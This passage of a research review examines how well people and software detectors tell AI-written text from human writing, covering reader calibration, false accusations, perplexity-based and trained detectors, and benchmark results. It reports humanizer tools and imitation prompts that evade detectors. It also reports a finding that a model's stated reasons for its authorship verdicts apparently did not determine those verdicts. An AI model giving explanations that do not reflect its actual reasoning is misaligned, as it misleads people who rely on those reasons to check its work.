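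Accuracy varied widely around the average. Annotators scored between 97% and 100% on Chinese student essays and on answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and 99.8% on English peer reviews. On Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and tweets in Arabic dialects, they were right only half the time. The paper attributes the Wikipedia result to the amount of Wikipedia text in models' training data, and the tweet result partly to the shortness of tweets. Many of the datasets had only one annotator, so an apparent difference between languages may be a difference between annotators.

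Most annotators saw a human text and an AI text side by side, which makes the task easier. In a standard statistical model, a person who picks the human text in 87.6% of pairs would label about 79% of single texts correctly. Annotators judged single texts in only two datasets, scoring 50% on the Arabic tweets and 80% on a set of Russian academic summaries. The paired format does not fully explain the high accuracy, because three annotators still averaged 97% in a test with Chinese essays where a pair could contain two human texts or two AI texts.

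Wang and colleagues summarized what separated the two kinds of text:

- Human texts contained more concrete details, such as numbers, dates, names and links.
- AI texts lacked regional, cultural and religious nuance.
- Human texts varied more in length, structure, style and emotion.
- AI texts used tidy formatting, such as bullet points and bold type.
- AI texts in other languages sometimes contained stray English, or Chinese and Korean in the case of Japanese.

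The formatting clue may have inflated the scores. The paper acknowledges that human texts may have lost their layout when researchers collected and converted them. An annotator who picked the plainer text in a pair as the human one would then have been right because of the conversion rather than because of how the text was written.

The annotators then wrote prompts that told the models to avoid these weaknesses, for example by including specific details and varying the structure. In about half the cases they examined, the new texts fully or partly closed the gap. When the same people repeated the detection task on 13 datasets, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. Despite the instructions, AI peer reviews remained uniform in length and structure, Chinese essays still moved from "firstly" to "finally", and the Arabic tweets gained irrelevant hashtags.

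Ten annotators also said which texts they preferred, without being told who had written them. They chose the human text about half the time. They generally preferred human writing for the Chinese essays and answers, where they could nearly always identify the author. They chose an AI text at least two-thirds of the time for the summaries and tweets, where they often couldn't tell who had written it. For emotional questions on Zhihu, most preferred the AI answers, partly because some human answers were unkind.

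Wang and colleagues suggest that people favor human writing when they recognize it. But poor quality may also have made AI writing easier to recognize in some datasets. The annotators found the AI essays shallow and poorly connected, which would be a reason both to identify them as AI-written and to dislike them. Giving readers false authorship labels or comparing texts of equal quality would help separate these explanations.

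### How high accuracy fits with averages near chance

The 214 participants tested by Kalashnikova and colleagues averaged about 59% accuracy. A group would get that score if one reader in five were right 93% of the time and the rest guessed, or if everyone had a little skill. The experiment gives some support to uneven skill, since accuracy varied with participants' personal characteristics, though not with age.

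Most experiments recruit typical members of the public or people who know the subject of the text. Subject knowledge seems to help little. Ramos lists experiments in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not identify AI-written personal statements and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI advice from experts' advice. A psychologist can know what good advice contains without knowing how a model tends to phrase it.

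Longer texts give skilled readers more evidence. Articles in Russell and colleagues' experiment averaged about 600 to 800 words, far longer than a tweet or a dating profile. Yet the four non-experts read the same articles and did little better than chance, so extra text seems to help only readers who know what to look for.

Genre also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chein, Martinez and Barone in which participants correctly identified the author of 57% of news texts and 78% of social media comments. GPT-3.5 wrote the AI texts in both genres. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* points out that previous studies differ in genre, participants, language and model all at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes.

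The models' default style may be the most important factor. Russell and colleagues used one plain prompt for most of their AI articles, and the models wrote in the style that frequent users see every day. GPT-3, whose text Clark and colleagues' participants failed to detect in 2021, predates the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Sui found that text from models with this training differs more from human writing in predictability than text from models without it. Practiced readers may therefore have had more clues in 2025 than any reader had in 2021, at least when the person using the model did not try to hide them.

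Many people who use AI don't try to evade detection. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes an online survey, run in mid-2025, in which two raters looked for AI-written answers. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also pasted in answers or admitted using AI. Neither sign is proof, and the raters did not flag 11 other participants who showed them. The paper attributes the raters' success mostly to participants not trying to evade detection, and predicts that it will be temporary.

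### Will the skill last?

Five people are too few to show how common this ability is, and the newest model they were tested on dates from December 2024. Later evidence is more limited. Four reviewers recognized most of the research proposals written by 2026 models, but they were judging work in their own field.

Experts' knowledge goes out of date as models change. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, reports that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models. A reader who depends on a single clue can quickly become much less accurate when one feature of a model's style changes, as Expert 3 did. But the other four experts adapted to o1-pro without any feedback.

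Further training on human writing, called fine-tuning, threatens expert readers' accuracy more than better prompts do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred excerpts by human writers to those from models that had only been prompted. After researchers fine-tuned models on particular authors' books, the same kind of reader had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI excerpt for quality and 74% for fidelity to the author's style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that fine-tuning shrank the gap between expert and lay preferences for writing quality from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. It suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognize AI text. Both studies measured preference, so they give only indirect evidence about detection.

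Some differences between AI and human writing go beyond wording. *StoryScope* tested detection software that used only narrative choices, such as how a story handles its plot and themes. This software achieved more than 97% of the performance of software that could also use style. Human readers might learn to notice such choices, but the software's success doesn't show that they can.

Experienced readers also have to think to check for AI-written text. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study knew to look for it, but the AI users in Zhu and Molnar's research weren't prompted to and were hardly more suspicious than anyone else.

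## Does a reader's confidence show whether the judgement is right?

A reader's confidence usually doesn't show whether they are right about who wrote a text. In most experiments that measured confidence, readers who felt sure were right no more often than readers who hesitated. In one group, the confident readers were right less often.

Calibration is how closely a reader's confidence matches how often they are right. If a reader reports 80% confidence in each of 100 judgements, about 80 of them should be right. If only 55 are, the reader is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

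A reader's average confidence can also match their overall accuracy without showing which verdicts to trust. Suppose someone is 90% sure about 50 texts and 60% sure about another 50. If they get 45 right in the first set and 30 in the second, they are perfectly calibrated. If they get 38 right in each set, the total is almost the same, but their more confident verdicts are no more accurate than the others.

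The freelancers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5. On the GPT-4o articles, the non-experts averaged 4.03, although their accuracy was close to chance. The experts, who were right about 95% of the time, averaged 4.39, so confidence barely distinguished the two groups.

The experts were less confident when the articles were harder to judge. Their confidence averaged about 4.4 in the first three rounds and 4.21 when o1-pro wrote the articles. For the humanized articles, 15% of their confidence ratings were the lowest possible. Some of that doubt was justified, since in the last round Expert 3 missed every AI article and Expert 1 wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones as AI.

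### What feedback changed in the Czech experiment

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* tested whether readers can learn how far to trust their own judgement. Milička, Marklová and colleagues published the final version in 2025 as *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. The 254 participants were native Czech speakers, mostly students and graduates, with an average age of 24.

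The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of texts from a collection that includes blogs, fiction and transcribed speech, and asked it to continue each one in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of the model's continuation with about 100 words of the author's own. Each participant saw 17 pairs, picked the text in each that they thought was human, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn whether they were right either after every pair or only at the end.

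| | No feedback until the end | Feedback after each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change in the odds of being right for each extra point of confidence | 13% lower | 9% higher, but possibly chance |

Participants who received no feedback were less accurate when they felt more confident. When they gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

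This pattern disappeared among participants who received feedback. The paper describes confident participants in this group as justifiably confident, but the group's upward trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The difference between the two groups' trends is better supported, at about three times its standard error.

Feedback improved both readers' skill and their self-knowledge, but the two gains are measured in different units and cannot be compared directly. The gain in skill is better established. Readers gave about ten more correct answers per hundred, though they were still wrong one time in three. The gain in self-knowledge may matter more in practice. If each group's average accuracy is placed at the middle of the confidence scale, the fitted trends imply that the answers readers were most sure of were right about 45% of the time without feedback and 71% with it. The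 answers they were least sure of were right about 65% of the time without feedback and 59% with it. Most of the benefit therefore went to answers that readers felt sure about. Average confidence hardly changed, so feedback did not simply make readers less confident.

Readability probably explains much of the trouble. Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Those who received feedback relied on this assumption less. Several participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they kept relying on it.

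The experiment lasted one session and used one model, so it cannot show whether the improvement persists or carries over to other models. Feedback also helps only when the text contains usable clues. It did not help participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, who judged short profiles with few such clues.

### Teachers and other readers

Teachers had shown similar overconfidence with earlier models. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave 89 trainee teachers in Germany four English essays, two by school students and two by ChatGPT. The trainees rated their confidence in each verdict from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Their confidence averaged 77%, but they were right 49% of the time. A second group of 200 experienced teachers, mostly from Britain and North America, averaged 80% confidence and 55% accuracy. Neither group was reliably more confident when it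 was right than when it was wrong.

ChatGPT had written one weak essay and one good one, to match the quality of the students' essays. The published counts and confidence estimates are enough to calculate how the experienced teachers did on each kind of verdict.

| Verdict of experienced teachers | Average confidence | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak essay, by a student | 83% | 48% |
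| Good essay, by a student | 80% | 64% |
| Good essay, by AI | 77% | 64% |
| Weak essay, by AI | 74% | 39% |

Teachers were surest when they attributed a weak essay to a student, although those verdicts were wrong slightly more often than right. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the teachers did not realise a chatbot could write badly on request. The exact figures deserve little weight, because every teacher judged the same two ChatGPT essays. The error rate also depends on half the essays being AI-written. In a class where few students use AI, most "student" verdicts would be right regardless of the teacher's skill.

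In *Can you spot the bot?* (Waltzer, Pilegard and Heyman, 2024), UC San Diego researchers showed pairs of essays to 140 college instructors. The instructors identified the ChatGPT essay 70% of the time, and even confident participants struggled. In the group's earlier study of high school essays, confidence did not correlate with accuracy, according to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*.

At least one group of teachers was not clearly overconfident. *Can instructors detect AI-generated papers?* (2024) reports that writing instructors had moderate confidence but low accuracy, because only 35% of them classified all four essays correctly. Random guessing would achieve this about 6% of the time. Instructors who judged each essay correctly 77% of the time would achieve it about 35% of the time, so moderate confidence may have been appropriate.

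Newer models may make readers more confident in wrong judgements. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed 403 Japanese adults eight comments on public policy, seven by different AI systems and one by a person. 59% of participants thought a person had written the text by OpenAI's o1, compared with 44% for the one by GPT-4o, and participants were more confident in their verdicts on the o1 text. They were typically "somewhat confident" about the human text and "not very confident" about the others, yet 48% attributed the human text to AI and 45% to a person. Each system supplied a single text, so its topic or wording could explain these differences.

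Some evidence does link confidence to accuracy. Zaitsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Köbis and Mossink with GPT-2 poems in which more confident participants were more accurate. Confidence also seems to match accuracy better for pictures than for text. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judging photographs were right about 30% of the time at a confidence of 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time at 7. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), confidence and accuracy had a moderate correlation of 0.38 across 1,667 people. One possible reason is that a picture can show something visibly impossible, such as a malformed hand, while a fluent paragraph rarely contains anything so obvious.

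### False suspicion

Overconfident readers can wrongly accuse people of using AI. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025) asked 28 clinicians who teach at Imperial College London to think aloud while they judged short reflections on hospital placements. The clinicians wrongly attributed 14% to 36% of the students' reflections to AI, depending on the topic. Only 14 clinicians read each student text, so those rates are imprecise.

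The clinicians' reasons often conflicted. Some treated long sentences as a sign of AI, while others treated them as a sign of a student. Most assumed that any mistake pointed to a student, so careful writers risk being mistaken for AI. When the clues disagreed, clinicians often went with what they called gut instinct.

The Amazon reviews that Dibia collected show what evidence suspicious readers cite. They gave one to three stars to bestsellers in eight categories, from gardening to generative AI. A language model scored how strongly each of the 863 reviews alleged AI authorship, and Dibia checked the 38 highest-scoring ones by hand. Later coding found that two of them made no such claim. The other 36 gave these main reasons:

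| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Recognisable prose style | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Seven reviews relied mainly on visible AI output or a doubtful author, which other people can check. Most of the rest either cited qualities that human-written books also have or gave no reason. Some reviewers took bad grammar as evidence of AI, as did the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study.

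A book's subject also seems to affect how often readers suspect AI authorship. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also alleged AI authorship when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, history or self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI-written text, or their subject may make readers more likely to think of AI. Dibia's data cannot separate these explanations.

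Two accusations were almost certainly false, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The others are hard to verify, because a publication date can rule out ChatGPT only for older books and detection software makes mistakes. Dibia puts more trust in cases where several reviewers independently accuse the same book and cite concrete evidence. Eight books received two or more accusations, and reviewers cited such evidence for four of them. The sample can't be used to estimate how common suspicion is among readers generally, because it consists of prominent critical reviews and leaves out anyone who suspected AI but wrote nothing.

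Suspicion of AI use can hurt a writer even when it is wrong. In three experiments reported in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024), participants evaluated work by fictional freelance writers. Writers suspected of using AI received lower ratings for their writing and had worse hiring outcomes. Some of this link may run the other way, with participants suspecting AI because they disliked the writing.

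### Why experience at work may not help

The Czech participants improved because they learned the right answer within seconds, but people who check text at work seldom learn it at all. A teacher who accepts an AI-written essay as a student's own may never hear about the mistake. If a teacher accuses an honest student, the student's denial is weak evidence of the mistake, because a dishonest student would probably deny it too. Confessions confirm some correct suspicions, so checkers may remember those and never discover their mistakes. This could raise their confidence without improving their accuracy, though none of these studies measured that effect.

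Although the experts in Russell and colleagues' study did well without feedback, they had already seen a lot of text they knew was AI-written, through their own use of language models. But in the Czech experiment, people who often used language models did no better than others, perhaps because the question about use covered every kind of use and the passages were short.

An untested checker's confidence is weak evidence that their judgement is right. In Russell and colleagues' study, non-experts were only about 1.1 times as likely to answer "AI" for an AI article as for a human one, so an "AI" answer from them said almost nothing about who wrote the article. Experts were about 15 times as likely to do so over all five rounds. Both groups felt confident, and only their scores on articles of known authorship showed the difference in accuracy.

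It is easy to test whether a checker does better than chance. Someone who guesses on 20 texts, half of them AI-written, has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. It is harder to show that a checker rarely accuses honest writers. A checker who reads 60 human texts without making a false accusation could still have a false positive rate as high as 5%. The test texts should resemble those the checker normally reads, and the AI-written ones should come from current models. Milička and colleagues suggest adapting their experimental software so that teachers can test and train themselves.

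Recording the checker's confidence during the test would show whether their most confident verdicts deserve extra weight. Language models need the same check before anyone relies on their stated confidence. Desai and colleagues asked models to name a text's author and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17.5% confidence and was right 27% of the time.

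## How do software detectors work, and how accurate are they?

The best commercial detectors catch nearly all the text that current models write from a plain prompt, and they rarely flag human writing. They do worse when someone tells a model to imitate a particular author. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three leading detectors and found that they missed 10% to 18% of such imitations.

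Early tools were much less reliable. OpenAI withdrew its AI-text classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy (Emi and Spero, 2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*). *RAID* (2024) tested 12 detectors on a collection of more than six million AI texts and found that they were easily fooled by deliberate disguise, unfamiliar models and changes to how a model picks its words.

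### Measuring how predictable a text is

Some detectors use a language model to score text that it may not have written. For each token, the model gives the probability it would have assigned to that token, given the text so far. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. For a text of *L* tokens *x*₁ to *x*_L,

log perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ given all earlier tokens).

Suppose a model gives each of the four tokens in one text a probability of 1/2, and gives those in another 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The log perplexities are 0.69 and 1.39, which correspond to perplexities of 2 and 4. On average, the second text's tokens were as hard to predict as a random pick from four equally likely tokens. A detector that flags texts with a perplexity below 3 would flag only the first text.

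Low perplexity suggests AI authorship because models tend to choose probable words, but human text can also have low perplexity. Emi and Spero point out that perplexity-based detectors fail on human documents in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. The model has effectively memorised the text, so it assigns every word a high probability.

In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid relying on the raw score by measuring how it changes when the text is slightly altered. They reasoned that most small changes to a model's own text should lower its score, because the model has already favored the most likely words. A person's word choices don't follow the model's probabilities, so a small change may raise or lower the score.

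DetectGPT tests this in three steps. A second model makes many slightly altered copies of the text by blanking out about 15% of the words, two at a time, and filling the gaps. The scoring model then calculates the log probability of the original and of each copy. Finally, the detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's score:

*d* = log *p*(original) − average of log *p*(altered copies).

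The invented figures below show the calculation with four copies. Mitchell and colleagues used up to 100.

| Author | Original | Altered copies | Average of copies | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −40 | −44, −46, −43, −47 | −45 | 5 |
| Person | −60 | −58, −63, −61, −59 | −60.25 | 0.25 |

Mitchell and colleagues also divided *d* by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, which improved the results slightly. On fake news articles by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. Its AUROC was lower on GPT-NeoX's continuations of Wikipedia passages (0.79) than on GPT-2's (0.99).

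DetectGPT works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text. Users often don't know which model that was, and ChatGPT's probabilities were not available at the time. With a small substitute model as the scorer, DetectGPT performed so badly in Emi and Spero's own benchmark that they left it out of their detailed comparisons. DetectGPT is also slow, because the scoring model must process every altered copy of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this repeated scoring by using the model's probabilities for each token.

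*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) addressed a different weakness of perplexity. A detector usually has the text but not the prompt. If someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the unlikely combination of words gives the text high perplexity even though a model wrote it.

Their detector, Binoculars, compares the text's perplexity with how unpredictable a similar model's choices would have been at the same points. At each position *i*, the scoring model gives every possible token *v* a probability *p*ᵢ(*v*), and a closely related model gives it *q*ᵢ(*v*). Then

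log cross-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σᵢ Σᵥ *q*ᵢ(*v*) log *p*ᵢ(*v*),

and the Binoculars score is log perplexity divided by log cross-perplexity. A low score means that the actual words were less surprising than the related model's choices would be on average. Scores below 0.901 count as AI.

The first row below is a GPT-4 passage that Hans and colleagues use as an example, with the cross-perplexity calculated from the other two figures. The other rows are invented.

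| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara passage by GPT-4 | 2.20 | 3.0 | 0.73 | AI |
| Capybara passage by a person | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.03 | Human |
| Weather report by a person | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.95 | Human |

A perplexity threshold high enough to flag the GPT-4 passage would also flag the weather report. The ratio separates them because it accounts for the subject's effect on perplexity.

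Binoculars, a detector that uses two small open models and was not trained on ChatGPT text, detected more than 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Those samples came from ordinary prompts, with no attempt to evade detection. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, Binoculars detected only two of the 30 humanized articles.

### Training a classifier on its own mistakes

The other main approach is to train a neural network on texts labelled "human" or "AI", adjusting it until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody has to specify which features to look for, but the network may learn the wrong ones. If all the human examples are restaurant reviews and all the AI examples are essays, the network can separate them perfectly by learning to recognise writing about food.

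Emi and Spero describe how the company Pangram dealt with this problem in an early version of its detector. For each human text in the training set, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same subject and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gave the name of the business, the star rating and the number of words. For a student essay, the model first suggested a title for the original and then wrote a new essay under that title. The developers also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay" so that the classifier could not rely on them.

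More data of this kind soon stopped helping. Most examples were easy, so the network learned little from them, and even a million randomly chosen examples did not raise accuracy above 98%. The developers therefore looked for difficult examples:

1. They trained a classifier on about 40,000 examples from each genre.
2. They ran it on a pool of human texts, which numbered about 28 million in all.
3. They collected human texts that it wrongly flagged and generated a mirror for each.
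4. They added both to the training set, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process for as long as it improved.

This is a form of hard negative mining, in which the "negatives" are human texts. It reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on about four million human texts held out of training. For Wikipedia articles, the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. The procedure collects only human texts that were wrongly flagged, so it mainly targets false accusations rather than missed AI text.

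The texts in that test came from the same sources as the training data. A harder test used emails from the energy company Enron, after the developers had left all email out of the training data. The false positive rate was 0.8%, which is low but 40 times the overall rate.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of the two approaches a detector uses. The original version of GPTZero, another commercial detector, used perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies within a text. Epoch AI still describes GPTZero this way, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier trained on human and AI text. GPTZero's method has probably changed, but outsiders cannot inspect the product to check.

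### Four detectors on the same texts

Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with RoBERTa-base, an open-source detector that OpenAI trained to recognise text from GPT-2. They declared no financial interest in any of the products.

One dataset contains 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and of similar length.

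For the main comparison, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold separately for each genre to maximise its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The table shows the percentage of human texts flagged, followed by the percentage of AI texts missed, averaged over the four models.

| Genre | Average words in human texts | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 1.7 / 1.0 | 2.4 / 3.3 |
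| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 2.2 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 4.0 |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 2.4 |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.8 |
| Résumés | 790 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 1.0 |

All three commercial detectors made more mistakes on short texts. RoBERTa-base was useless because it flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts as AI-written, depending on the genre. Its failure shows how inaccurate a detector can become over time when its training examples come from a single old model.

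These results favor the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same texts they used to measure the errors. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4, 19% of those by Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% of those by GPT-4.1, but under 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its best threshold for novels was 0.003, so a user who assumed 0.5 was the natural cutoff would have missed many AI-written passages. At 0.5, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of each model's texts, and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%.

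Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words separately. Pangram still missed few of the AI passages and flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI reviews and blog posts, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. Pangram did worst on news passages by Claude Opus 4, missing 22%, but the published percentages imply that this was only two of nine passages. Some short AI texts may also have been unusually easy to catch, such as a published example in which Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke about people with dwarfism.

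Finally, Jabarian and Imas ran every AI text through StealthGPT, a humanizer. The share of texts that the detectors then missed depended on the genre and the original model:

- Pangram missed between 0% and 5%.
- Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%.
- GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.
- RoBERTa-base missed between 15% and 95%.

The rewriting could damage the text. In one published example, it added a court defeat and a garbled passage about "Basin cities" to a news story about a failed bill in North Dakota. Anyone who wanted a usable article would have had to repair it, and the experiment did not test whether repaired versions still triggered the detectors.

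The human texts came from public collections, including Yelp reviews and out-of-copyright novels. Pangram's 2024 training pool contained 15 million reviews and seven million books, so its detector may have trained on some of the test texts. This would make its measured false positive rate lower than its rate on new writing.

### Setting a policy cap

A detector can have a low average error rate and still be unusable at the level of risk an institution accepts. Jabarian and Imas therefore also compared the detectors under policy caps, their term for the highest false positive rate an institution will tolerate. The table shows how much AI text each detector missed when they adjusted its threshold to stay within the cap.

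| AI texts missed (%) | Pangram, 0.5% cap | Originality.ai, 0.5% cap | GPTZero, 0.5% cap | Pangram, 1% cap | Originality.ai, 1% cap | GPTZero, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 100 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.4 | 23.0 | 100 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 100 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

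Pangram alone met the 0.5% cap while still detecting AI text. Originality.ai slightly exceeded it, at 0.55%. GPTZero complied only by flagging nothing.

GPTZero's performance collapsed under the stricter cap on false positives because about 14 human texts received scores near the top of its scale. Its false positive rate was therefore 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and the only threshold that cleared those texts also cleared every AI text. The 1% cap allowed these errors, and under it GPTZero missed fewer AI texts than Originality.ai on three of the four models.

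A cap's reliability depends on the sample used to set it. With a cap of 0.5%, about ten of the 1,992 human texts determine the threshold. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their collection is too small to measure this, since a single mistake is already 0.05%. An institution that wants to guarantee such a rate needs tens of thousands of human texts, preferably of the kind it will be checking.

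### Tests on 2026 models

RAID is now a common benchmark for detectors, and results on it have improved greatly. In a 2025 competition, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, nine teams submitted 23 detectors, and several caught more than 99% of RAID's AI texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the human-written ones. But the teams had trained their detectors on text from the same genres and models that appeared in the test, and a 5% false positive rate would be too high to support most accusations of AI use.

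In *Pangram 3.3* (May 2026), Masrour, Spero and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 0.01% and a miss rate of 0.93% on a random sample of 66,855 RAID texts. They work for Pangram but warn against relying on such figures, because developers can easily train on a benchmark once it is public. RAID's AI texts also come from models released by 2024.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) partly updated the RAID test by combining 200 of its human texts with 200 new AI texts. GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the new texts, each starting from the first four words of a human one. Pangram and GPTZero classified all 400 correctly. With 200 texts of each kind, the true error rates could still be as high as about 1.5%.

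Epoch AI ran a harder and more informative test. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all published before 2022 and split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages by an author and wrote a new one in that author's style. Each model then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a short, plain prompt. Because the two passages shared a topic and a model, comparing them isolates the effect of the imitation prompt fairly well.

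| Percentage of passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI from a plain prompt, missed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Imitations of fiction, missed | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitations of blogs, missed | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitations of scientific writing, missed | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch would reduce the miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Even so, making the imitations required only a few samples of someone's writing and no special software. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, though that figure comes from only 33 passages. Scientific prose follows stricter conventions than fiction, which may leave fewer differences for a detector to find.

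Detectors can also miss text from new models. Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that its detector had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human in the preceding weeks. It retrained the detector and reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI tested the retrained version, so the near-perfect results it reported on plain prompts don't show how well the detector performs in the weeks after a model's release.

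*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, July 2026) announced a new version with a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures cannot all describe the same set of scores and texts, because a detector with those two error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.996. Pangram also reported catching 98.8% of texts from 13 humanizers, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

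Desai and colleagues provide some outside evidence on the next version, Pangram 4.1, although two of them, Emi and Russell, also contributed to the Pangram 4 report. In their detection data, drawn from 24 public collections, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English, so its true false positive rate on such texts is probably below about 0.03%. To make the measurement fair, the researchers had to remove human texts that they suspected of containing machine translation or AI-written summaries, but the documents that users check in practice have not been filtered this way.

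The same paper shows that specialised detectors no longer have a clear advantage. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a written prompt, matched Pangram's detection rate and flagged one human text as AI-written. Another general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per thousand documents, while Pangram 4.1 cost $376. Pangram was the cheapest commercial detector in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 comparison, but the company has since raised its price.

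General models can explain their verdicts, which gives a human checker something to examine, but the stated reasons may not determine the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date before ChatGPT's release as proof that a human wrote the text. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

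General models and Pangram also disagreed more often about recent news, with verdicts matching on 93% to 98% of 1,000 articles published after the models' release. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote those articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was wrong. But it suggests that the nearly perfect scores on public collections are somewhat optimistic. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) also found that the ranking of detectors changed greatly with the dataset and the measure of success, and that detectors performed poorly on new human texts in high-risk fields.

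### Is there a limit to detection?

Better models might eventually write text that no detector can identify. Sadasivan and colleagues formalized this concern in 2023 using the total variation distance (TV), the largest possible difference between the probability that an AI text has some property and the probability that a human text has it. TV is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 when their distributions don't overlap.

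"The detector flags this text" is itself such a property. A detector's true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by no more than TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Applying this limit at every threshold and calculating the area under the resulting curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

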